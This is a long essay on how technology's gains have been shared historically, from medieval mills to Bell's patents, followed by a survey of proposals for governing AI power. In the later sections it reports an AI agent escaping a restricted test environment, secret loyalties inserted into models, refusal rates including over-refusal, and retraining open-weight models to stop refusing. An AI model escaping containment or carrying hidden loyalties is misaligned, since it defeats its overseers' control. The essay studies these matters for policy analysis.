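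Medieval mills show what happens when workers lack bargaining power. A watermill could replace dozens of people grinding grain by hand, but in England lords and abbeys owned many of the mills and often forced tenants to use them for a fee. When a clergyman named Herbert built his own windmill in 1191, the abbot of Bury St Edmunds ordered him to take it down. At St Albans, an abbot confiscated his tenants' hand mills and paved a floor with the stones. The Irish Times (2023) notes in its review of the book that much of the medieval surplus paid for cathedrals while living standards stagnated. But population growth also held wages down. English wages rose after the Black Death killed perhaps half the population, even though the lords still owned their mills.

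Owners can also choose which technology to develop. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, combines this choice with institutions in one framework, which sets out how a society could divide its resources under each technology available to it. These made-up numbers illustrate the idea:

| | Total output | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that help workers | 100 | 60 | 40 |
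| Machines that replace workers | 90 | 30 | 60 |

The owners choose the machines, although society produces less with them. The workers could offer to accept 35 if the owners kept the tools, and both sides would be better off than with the machines. But the owners would have to trust the workers not to demand 60 again the following year.

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) cites a history of a similar case at Cyrus McCormick's farm machinery factory in Chicago in the 1880s. McCormick's son was fighting a union of skilled metal moulders, and he spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years, but by then they had helped it destroy the union.

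According to Viswanath's *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that technology serves the agendas of powerful people until others challenge them. They want governments to steer innovation away from replacing workers. In *Book review*, Noahpinion was not convinced that this is necessary. Steering innovation would also be difficult, because its effect on jobs is hard to predict. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work, but the economist James Bessen found that they also made branches cheaper to run. American banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers did not fall for about three decades.

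### Slow wage growth in industrial Britain

Britain was the first country to industrialise, but its workers gained little for decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, around the time the pause was ending.

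| Period | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

During the pause, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to around 50%, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. Labour's share had recovered by 1900.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the recovery partly to institutions, such as unions and wider voting rights, and partly to new technologies such as railways, which created jobs for engineers, clerks and station staff. Allen's explanation depends very little on institutions. Suppose a mill has 100 spinners and 100 machines, and an invention lets each spinner look after two machines. The mill could now use 200 machines but has only 100. Because machines are scarce and spinners are plentiful, profits rise but wages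 don't. Wages start to rise once the mill has enough machines to keep all the spinners busy.

The profits paid for those machines. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landowners about 14% of their rents, while workers saved almost nothing. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow as fast as output. Population growth delayed this, because every new worker needed equipment and housing. When Allen simulated the same period without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared.

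Allen fitted his model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, so it was bound to get those two years right. But it also reproduced the timing of the changes between them, which he had not built in. The dates of Britain's reforms also support his account. Wages began to catch up around 1840, but most working men couldn't vote before 1867, and unions lacked full legal protection until 1871. Parliament lifted its ban on unions in 1824, but that seems too small a change to explain such a large shift.

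Institutions probably explain more of what happened later in the nineteenth century. Until 1875, a British worker who left a job before the contract ended could go to prison, and employers brought thousands of prosecutions a year. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman (2013) found that after Parliament abolished this penalty, wages rose more in the counties where employers had prosecuted the most workers.

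The recovery also depended on early machines needing people to run them, which may not be true of AI. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was about 0.2 in 1810, meaning that machines could not easily replace workers. If AI pushed the elasticity above 1, further investment would increase the owners' share of income instead of restoring the workers' share.

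### The dispute over British wages

The economic historian Gregory Clark doubts that the pause happened as Allen describes it. Using different prices and a lower estimate of economic growth, he concluded that manual workers' incomes rose much faster than output per person. Allen replies that Clark estimated incomes around 1800 partly from rents on newly let property, which were higher than average rents because prices were rising. Clark's wage figures also show a milder pause, and Allen's model fits them almost as well.

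In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) offers a third reading, in which workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker but their share of national income changed little. This can happen if the goods workers made became cheaper compared with the goods they bought.

For example, a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 1 shilling each, and she is paid 6 of the 10 shillings. Later she makes 15 yards a week, but the price has fallen to 0.8 shillings a yard, so the cloth sells for 12 shillings and her 60% share is 7.2. If her food and rent now cost 20% more, 7.2 shillings buys what 6 did before. Her output has risen by half and her employer's share hasn't changed, but she is no better off.

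If Crafts is right, employers did not take a larger share of income during the pause, and the workers' problem was partly the cost of living. From 1815 to 1846, a Parliament dominated by landowners kept grain prices up by restricting imports. Allen thinks this had only a minor influence on the pause, since his model reproduces it without the restrictions. On either account, some workers did much worse than average. Handloom weavers' earnings collapsed as their trade became overcrowded and power looms spread. When textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

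### The cotton gin and American slavery

British mills needed raw cotton, but the variety that grew best across most of the American South had sticky seeds, so a person could clean only about a pound of it a day by hand. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a cotton gin that pulled the fibres through narrow slots that held the seeds back, and it could clean about 50 pounds a day. American cotton exports rose from about half a million pounds in 1793 to more than 90 million in 1810.

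The cotton gin replaced labour in cleaning cotton but greatly increased the demand for labour to plant and pick it. That would normally raise the wages of free workers, but enslaved people received no wage, so it raised the price owners paid for them. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Slaveholders and traders moved around a million of them from older states such as Virginia to the new cotton lands, often separating them from their families.

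Enslaved people also gained nothing when they produced more. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode (2008) found that the amount of cotton the average worker picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. Slaveholders kept the gain, whether it came mainly from better varieties of cotton, as Olmstead and Rhode argue, or from systematic torture, as the historian Edward Baptist argues.

Whitney himself profited little from the cotton gin. He and his partner demanded two fifths of the cotton that planters cleaned with it, but the machine was so simple that planters built their own. By the time the courts upheld his patent in 1807, it had almost expired. Because the gin was easy to copy, the gains spread to planters, mill owners and people around the world who bought cheaper cloth, but not to the people who picked the cotton.

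The gin was only one cause of slavery's expansion. The United States government also drove Native Americans off the land where planters wanted to grow cotton, and British demand for cotton would have kept growing regardless of who cleaned it. The gin also did not require slavery, since by 1880, 15 years after abolition, the South was growing more cotton than ever. But most freed people had received no land, and many worked as tenants who owed part of their crop to a landowner. White southerners used violence and new laws to stop them from voting, so the tenants had little power to change these terms.

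### Steamships and trade

Steamships reached almost every country within a few decades, so researchers can compare the effects of the same technology under different institutions. Sailing ships had to follow the winds, so a round trip from Lisbon to Cape Verde took them about as long as one to Salvador in Brazil. A steamship could make the Cape Verde trip in half the time it needed for Salvador. Steam therefore cut travel times to trading partners much more for some countries than for others, for reasons unrelated to how well those countries were governed.

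Pascali's *The Wind of Change* (2017) used this accident as a natural experiment. For the 2014 working paper, he calculated the fastest routes by sail and by steam between the main ports of 129 countries and combined them with trade records from 1850 to 1900. Trade followed sailing times until about 1860 and steamship times after 1870. He estimated that steamships accounted for about half of the growth in international trade in that period.

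On average, countries that traded more because of steam became less urban and less densely populated than they would otherwise have been. Pascali used these measures in place of income because he had income figures for only 52 countries. The losses came in countries where little restrained the ruler. Trade increased both measures in countries that scored at least 5 out of 7 for limits on the ruler's power in 1860.

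Pascali explained in an article for the LSE that someone who builds a textile mill can't easily move it, so a ruler can seize the profits, or a large customer can refuse to pay the agreed price. A wheat farmer can more easily find another buyer. Investors will therefore build factories mainly where courts and parliaments protect them. Cheaper shipping increased the non-agricultural share of exports only in countries with stronger limits on their rulers.

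The direction of these results is more credible than their size. By the working paper's estimates, doubling trade would reduce population density by more than 80% in a country with weak limits on its ruler, which is hard to believe. The instrumental variables Pascali used to compare institutions were weak predictors, scoring about 6 on a test where economists usually want at least 10. Half of the countries whose institutions he rated were colonies in 1860, and foreign governments set their trade rules, so the study may partly measure the effects of empire.

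### Do institutions cause growth?

Pascali also had to separate the effect of institutions from that of other differences between countries. He used the death rates of early European settlers, a method Acemoglu, Johnson and James Robinson introduced in 2001. Europeans settled in large numbers where few of them died, and they set up courts and assemblies to protect their own property. Where disease killed most settlers, colonial powers sent a few officials to extract wealth. If those death rates affect incomes today only through institutions, researchers can use them to estimate how much institutions affect income.

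Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta and colleagues (2004) challenged this assumption in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* Settlers also brought their education and skills, which could explain the later prosperity equally well. Glaeser and colleagues found that a country's level of schooling in 1960 predicted its growth over the next 40 years, while the limits on its ruler's power did not. They also argued that common measures of institutions often reflect a ruler's choices rather than lasting rules, so a dictator who chooses to leave property alone can score as well as a government that is required to. South Korea became much richer under military rulers and did not hold free presidential elections until 1987.

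The death rates themselves are disputed. David Albouy (2012) pointed out that for 36 of the 64 countries in the original study, the figures came from another country, often a neighbour the researchers thought similar. Acemoglu, Robinson and Francisco Gallego (2014) defended the theory by comparing places where Protestant missionaries had opened different numbers of schools. They found that institutions still had a large effect and that schooling mattered less than Glaeser and colleagues had estimated.

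The evidence from settler deaths is therefore too weak to show that limits on rulers cause growth. But a country can grow without most people benefiting, and South Korea's history partly supports Acemoglu and Johnson on how the gains come to be shared. Before its rapid growth, South Korea transferred much of its farmland from landlords to tenants and began building schools for almost every child. These institutional changes, in property law and public services, may have helped share the gains even though voters had little control over the government.

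### The decree that opened Bell's patents

Governments can also change who has access to an existing technology. In 1949 the American government sued to break up the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephone network and made over 90% of its telephone equipment. Bell's laboratories had just invented the transistor, the basic switch in modern electronics. The Defense Department objected that it needed Bell's research, and the government settled with Bell in 1956. Bell had to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

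*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) uses patent citations to test whether other companies then built on Bell's inventions, because a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. Their 2017 working paper compared 4,533 of Bell's patents with about 70,000 from other owners that covered the same technologies, dated from the same years and had received as many citations by 1949. Both groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. Other companies' citations of Bell's patents then rose by 17% over five years relative to the comparison patents. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies.

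Citations to Bell's patents began to increase in 1955, a year before the decree, but Bell had already offered to license its patents in 1954, so companies could have expected the decree. Companies that gained nothing from the decree, including three that already had licensing agreements with Bell, did not begin to cite Bell's patents more. This makes it less likely that citations increased simply because Bell's technologies had become fashionable.

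In telecommunications, where Bell's monopoly had prompted the lawsuit, innovation did not increase. Anyone could use Bell's designs to make a better telephone, but Bell's local companies bought from Bell's own factory and refused to connect phones made by anyone else. The free patents were useful only in industries that Bell didn't control. Bell had offered to license its patents for reasonable fees to avoid a break-up. The decree made the licences free, but Bell kept its monopoly. A company that published its AI models but controlled the chips, or the apps through which people used AI, might likewise give up little.

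Citations measure new inventions but don't show who became richer. Still, the decree helped create a new industry. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip company Intel, credited the lawsuit with letting the commercial semiconductor industry start.

### How much innovators keep

The best evidence that gains can spread without special policy is Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept only about 2% of the value they created. He calculated that an innovator at first keeps about 7% of an innovation's value, and this profit shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up.

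Suppose an invention is worth 100 a year to society for ever. The inventor keeps 7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. With a discount rate of 9% a year, which counts later money as worth less, the inventor's profits are worth about 26 today and the invention's total value is about 1,211. The inventor therefore keeps 2.2% of the total.

Richard Arkwright patented a cotton-spinning machine in 1769 and licensed it for high fees. A court cancelled his main remaining patent in 1785, and within a few years more than a hundred British mills were using his methods. A pound of fine cotton yarn cost 38 shillings in 1786 and less than 7 in 1807. Arkwright still died one of the richest men in England, but most of the value went to people who bought cloth.

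Competition spread these gains, but it depended on a court willing to rule against a rich manufacturer. The law also limited monopolies in the United States from 1948 to 2001, the period Nordhaus studied. Patents expired after about 17 to 20 years and the government sometimes sued monopolies, so his average can't show how much innovators would keep without such rules. His data also end before today's largest technology companies grew to anything near their present size.

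Nordhaus's estimate divides the gains between innovators and everyone else, so it leaves out what happens to workers. A handloom weaver could buy cheaper cloth and still lose his livelihood. People who picked cotton in Mississippi helped make cloth cheaper worldwide and received nothing. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that inventors will keep most of the value of AI, but it is not a good reason to assume that workers will share in it.

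### Can a tool favour one kind of society?

Cereals helped states grow partly because tax collectors could easily seize them, so a technology's physical properties can matter regardless of what its users intend. Winner argues that technologies have political effects in two ways. Someone can design a device so that it settles a dispute in one group's favour, as McCormick's moulding machines did. Other technologies seem to require a certain political arrangement, or at least to fit it best.

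His most famous example of deliberate design is a set of about 200 low bridges on Long Island, near New York. According to a biography of Robert Moses, the official who built them, he made some too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people away from the beach at the end of the road. But Bernward Joerges (1999) pointed out that the law already banned buses from such roads and that people could reach the beach by other routes, so the bridges may have made little difference even if Moses had that motive.

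The tomato harvester had larger effects, although nobody seems to have intended them. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut tomato plants and shook off the fruit, and they bred tougher tomatoes that could survive it. The machine cost more than $50,000. Over ten years, that is more than $5 a ton for a farm growing 1,000 tons a year, and more than $50 a ton for a farm growing 100. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while total production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated about 32,000 jobs.

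The law affected when growers replaced workers with machines. Until the end of 1964, growers could hire Mexican workers under a government programme, which the government ended partly to raise wages for American farm workers. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) found that wages did not rise as a result, partly because growers quickly adopted machines such as the tomato harvester. A rule meant to help workers can fail if employers can replace those workers with machines.

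Nuclear technology is the clearest test of Winner's claim about political arrangements. An atomic bomb has to stay under strict central control because one unauthorised use could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Some activists in the 1970s warned that even nuclear power might be safe only in a totalitarian state. France has generated most of its electricity from nuclear reactors since the 1980s and has remained a democracy, so that claim was wrong. But the French government adopted its main building programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament, which fits the weaker claim that some technologies make central decisions easier.

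A tool can also shape what people consider normal. Pulling a plough or controlling the animals takes a lot of upper-body strength, so men did most of the fieldwork where farmers used ploughs, while women often farmed with hoes elsewhere. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), by Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, tested the old idea that this division of work shaped beliefs about gender roles. It found that people whose ancestors used ploughs now hold less equal views about women, and that fewer women in those societies have jobs, own businesses or sit in parliament.

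Societies that already favoured men might have been quicker to adopt the plough. Alesina and colleagues therefore compared places that suited wheat and barley, which benefit from ploughing, with places that suited sorghum and millet, which benefit less. The link between the plough and beliefs favouring men held in this comparison. It also held among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country under the same laws, but whose parents came from different farming traditions. This is good evidence that a tool can affect beliefs long after most people have stopped using it. But later institutions can outweigh this effect. Swedish farmers used ploughs for centuries, and Sweden now has one of the highest rates of female employment in the world, helped by public childcare and separate taxation of husbands and wives.

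### Conditions that decide who gains

Four conditions explain much of why some technologies enriched most people and others did not: who owns the technology, whether it raises demand for labour, whether rivals can copy it, and whether the people it harms can organise. Neither institutions nor technology alone can explain all of these cases.

| Technology | Main owners | Demand for labour | Could rivals copy it? | Could those harmed organise? |
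|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval mills | Lords and abbeys | Fell | Lords often forbade it | Rarely |
| British spinning machines | Factory owners | Fell for hand spinners, later rose overall | Yes, once the patents ended | Unions were illegal until 1824 |
| Cotton gin | Planters | Rose sharply | Yes | Slaveholders suppressed it by force |
| Bell's inventions | Bell | Rose in new electronics firms | After 1956, outside telecommunications | Yes, and the government sued for them |
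| Tomato harvester | Large growers | Fell | Yes, but only large farms could afford it | They sued, but the harvester stayed |

When rivals can copy a technology and customers can choose between them, competition lowers prices even if the first owner is rich and selfish. Nordhaus's argument is strong in these cases, and a government mainly has to keep the market open.

Demand for labour helps workers only if they can leave. After Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, so many people quit the monotonous work that he had to hire several times as many workers in a year as he employed at any one time. In 1914 he roughly doubled their pay to $5 a day. Cotton planters needed workers at least as badly, but could force them to stay.

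Ownership matters most when a technology needs few workers and rivals can't copy it. Oil is one example, and Norway's people benefited from it because the state taxed the oil companies heavily and owned a large part of the industry. Where people can organise, they can also change the other three conditions, for example by taxing owners, ending criminal penalties for leaving a job or opening up patents. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is strongest on this point. The order of events also matters, because people find it harder to win such rules once they have lost their bargaining power.

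AI could combine these conditions in an unusual way. Rivals have so far copied leading models within months, as British mills copied Arkwright's machines. If that continues, customers would get most of the gains. But if AI also reduced the demand for labour across the economy, displaced workers could not move into new jobs as the children of hand spinners did. Any gains they received beyond cheaper goods would then depend on ownership and political power.

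## Institutions proposed to keep AI's power and benefits widely shared

If most people gained nothing from AI except cheaper goods, the rest of the gains would go to whoever owned it. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes the simplest remedy, which is for the owners to promise away a share before they are rich. An AI company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if those profits ever reached a large fraction of the world's economic output.

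### What a windfall clause would pay

In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion a year and a company makes $3 trillion in profit, it owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $400 billion on the remaining $2 trillion. The table shows the total divided equally among either 340 million Americans or 8.2 billion people worldwide.

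| Company's yearly profit | Company pays | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | $26 | $1 |
| $3 trillion | $409 billion | $1,200 | $50 |
| $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | $20,000 | $830 |

For someone who lives on $3 a day, $50 is about 5% of a year's income and $830 is about 75%. No company has earned even $1 trillion in a year, so the clause would matter only if AI concentrated income far beyond any level seen before.

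A company might sign because the promise costs almost nothing while huge profits are unlikely, and because signing may please employees, customers and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law would allow such a promise, as it allows ordinary corporate giving.

The payments depend heavily on how profits are divided among companies. Three companies with profits of $1 trillion each would owe $27 billion in total, a fifteenth of what one company with profits of $3 trillion would owe. In the future Goldstein and Salib describe, four companies each take in $10 trillion and keep 1% as profit, or $100 billion, so none of them would owe anything. A company could also keep its profits low by spending its income on research.

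Enforcement is a bigger worry. A court can enforce a contract, which makes it stronger than the landowners' promise to the workers, but a company that earned 3% of the world's output might be able to change the law or move. OpenAI made a similar promise when it limited its investors' returns, and it removed the limit in 2025, long before its profits came near it.

### Public funds and taxes on capital

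A government can tax a company without its consent. Trammell and Patel's progressive tax on capital and the tax on AI use in *Position* would both raise money every year. Economists disagree about what to tax first. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour taxing consumption while AI is replacing workers, and taxing AI systems later if they came to use a growing share of the economy's resources.

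A public wealth fund would instead own part of the companies. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included national funds with stakes in AI. A fund that owns 10% of a company has a claim to 10% of its value even if the company reinvests all its profits or books them in a tax haven, so the fund avoids two weaknesses of the windfall clause.

Alaska has the best-known fund that pays people directly. The state saves part of its oil income and has sent almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. But in 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. If Alaskans had lived on the dividend, they would have lost about half their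 income.

A government that owned much of the AI industry would profit from it, and so might regulate it more gently. It could also use its shareholder votes to direct the companies. Norway's fund limits both problems by investing only abroad and holding at most 10% of a company's voting shares. The United States could hardly invest only abroad, because most of the valuable AI companies are American. Non-voting shares would limit the government's control over the companies, but it would still benefit from high profits.

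Funds and taxes can replace lost wages but not lost bargaining power, so people would still need some way to restrain whoever controlled the AI.

### Splitting control of the strongest systems

Forethought proposes that no one inside an AI company should be able to change a model alone. Separate teams would handle each stage of development, several people would review all code, and anyone who wanted to use a version without safeguards would need others' permission. Right after training, the company would calculate a digital fingerprint of the model and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If someone later altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies.

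These rules make it harder to insert a secret loyalty, but they leave gaps. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was already there when the company took the fingerprint. Researchers also routinely retrain models, and any retraining could produce a version that doesn't follow the rules. Approval by several people adds little protection if the chief executive can dismiss them all.

To prevent exclusive access to AI's abilities, Forethought proposes sharing each one according to how dangerous it is. Systems that are good at political strategy would be available widely, or at least to every political party. The people who protect critical computer systems would get hacking abilities first. Weapons design would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it. Employees and auditors would also have access to the AI that does AI research, so that they had a chance of finding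 anything it had been used to hide.

Like Bell's free patents, shared AI models may achieve little if their developer still controls the chips they run on. Each additional group with access could also leak the models.

### Who chooses the auditor

Outside audits are meant to catch what a company hides or fails to notice, but companies often choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant hired a private firm to measure its pollution. For half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors randomly, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

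This is strong evidence that an auditor's independence matters, at least when the auditor knows what to measure, but nobody has an equally reliable way to detect a secret loyalty in an AI system.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An earlier draft assigned the audits to organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, according to the newspaper's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Licensing alone wouldn't remove the conflict of interest seen in the Gujarat experiment if developers could still choose the auditor that suited them.

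An evaluator also needs the power to act on what it finds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework under which CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release but could not block any release. If CAISI missed its deadline because it was short-staffed, the developer could release the model anyway. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute suggests that the government might do better to run the tests itself than to build a new industry of private assessors.

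### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei proposed much stronger government powers in November 2026, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, instead of waiting until they sold it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block a release or even a training run, and an agency would stop any model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train.

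Outside evaluators would also work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do. Access alone is not enough, however. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

The newest part of the plan is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. It is meant to reduce the danger that a company's AI could turn a small lead into a large one. However good AI became at research, a 90-day wait would let such models help build their successors at most four times a year, compared with 26 times for a 14-day wait. The rule would therefore restrict developers more as AI got faster, which is when its supporters most want it to. But a developer might avoid the wait by making many small improvements,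 none of which counted as a much stronger model.

Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice, but Anthropic chose its length and can decide when to end it.

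### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". A shared limit would let careful companies slow down without falling behind less careful ones.

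OpenAI suggests measuring a model's ability by perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives the correct next word a probability of about one in eight on average scores 8. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using this measure would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

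More basically, the proposal lacks a specific first limit, an inspector and a penalty, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI says it paused the training of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This suggests that a company will sometimes stop after a scare, but it is weak evidence that four or five rivals would keep to an agreement for years. If they did, they would also get used to deciding together what AI the rest of the world could have, and the limits they wrote might favor them over newcomers.

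### AI that refuses illegal orders

Another approach is to build the rules into the models. O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents, at least those in sensitive government jobs, should refuse to break the law even when their superiors order it. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". Robots that followed the law would restore some of the protection that soldiers once provided by refusing orders.

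The law is often unclear when it matters most. If two people both claim to have won an election, an AI system that obeys the lawful president first has to decide which one is lawful. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal. Forethought points out that inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system might not break any law, so developers would have to forbid it separately.

A ruler can also change the law. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's consent. An AI system that followed the law literally would have obeyed the cabinet from then on. Giving AI systems a broader duty to protect democracy might avoid this, but somebody would have to decide what that duty required.

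Some developers already have such a rule. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Its tests for legitimacy are whether the person or group is gaining power by a fair process, can still be held to account by courts or voters, and is acting openly. OpenAI has a similar rule against eroding people's participation in civic life.

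### How models respond to requests for power

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested how often models refuse to help people gain power. They sent 576 requests in three equal groups to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They added 192 requests that would not shift power but that a cautious model might still refuse, such as a request for very dark fiction. The examples in the table are invented.

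| Type of request | Example | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | Help me become a respected expert | 3.1% |
| Take power from someone without gaining any | Help me get the chairman removed | 14.5% |
| Take power for oneself | Help me replace the chairman | 23.6% |
| No change in power | Write a very dark story | 20.3% |

Refusal rates followed the same order across the three kinds of power request for all 24 models. The models refused power grabs about 6 percentage points more often than the sum of the first two rates would predict. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from one individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. That is the right pattern for a safeguard against the worst cases, but on average the models still gave some help with more than half of the requests targeting a society.

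Refusing more of these requests is not necessarily better. None of them mentioned illegal or harmful methods, and replacing a chairman is usually legitimate, so a model that refused every request would be useless to an honest candidate. It may matter more that the models' responses depended little on how powerful the person already was, since a rule against concentrating power ought to treat a newcomer and a dominant company differently. Martorell and colleagues found no clear effect of existing power within any of the three groups, and only a modest one when they combined them.

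Refusal rates also varied between models, from 1% of the power requests to 35%, so someone refused by one model could try another. The models were more likely to refuse if the request came from an AI agent. They were slightly more willing to help people take power from the United States and its allies than from China and its allies, whichever country had developed the model.

The experiment measured only the first reply to a single message, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, they refused less often with reasoning switched on. One AI model judged all the replies, and it agreed with the majority of human judges on 88% of a sample of 60. A serious plotter would also be unlikely to announce the goal, and could instead ask for a staff list one day and a legal opinion the next, so that each request would look harmless.

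AI models' refusals do least to restrain the people most able to seize power. The head of an AI company might use a version without safeguards, and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse. Rules inside models therefore need the audits and shared permissions to protect them, and someone must have the authority to require both.

### The danger of a strong regulator

Whoever controls an agency that can stop training runs has power over every AI company. A president could use that power to punish a company that refused an order, or to help a friendly one. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that this fear is realistic. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it a serious problem that the government can use legally doubtful powers, which weren't designed for frontier AI, against a company without due process. It wants Congress to act as soon as possible.

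The case for a strong authority is that nothing weaker can stop a race, just as the two villages needed a court that could fine raiders. Some people go further and call for a single national AI project under government control. Forethought accepts that this could reduce racing and make models harder to steal. But nobody outside the project would have the skill to check its models, and the army would have no other supplier. Forethought therefore advises against such a project unless it is needed to reduce other dangers.

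Amodei wants the law to define how a federal agency makes its decisions, so that it can't act arbitrarily or in secret. He also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and wants people to keep their right to sue a company whose carelessness harmed them, even if it obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. With both protections in place, a president who took control of the federal agency would still face state governments and courts.

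### Ostrom and overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career studying whether people need a single authority to solve collective action problems. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had shared pastures for centuries without ruining them, although many economists had assumed that only state control or private ownership could prevent such ruin. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each family send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count the cows, and the official who fined rule-breakers kept half of each fine.

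In the communities that succeeded, the users usually helped to make the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and rose with each offence. Where the resource was large, local groups usually worked within regional ones. A later review of 91 studies by Michael Cox and colleagues (2010) found good support for most of these principles. Ostrom also studied American police forces and found that small and medium-sized departments usually served similar neighbourhoods better than large departments did, although it made sense to share expensive services such as crime laboratories. She called a system of many overlapping authorities polycentric.

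*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes governing AI in this way, with citizens, governments, companies and AI systems all checking one another. Some existing proposals resemble Ostrom's principles. In June, for example, Anthropic proposed fines based on a company's worldwide revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

Whether many authorities restrain a company depends on how their powers combine. Suppose five bodies judge AI projects independently, and each approves 10% of the dangerous ones and rejects 10% of the safe ones.

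| Rule | Dangerous projects that go ahead | Safe projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body can approve | 41% | 0.001% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

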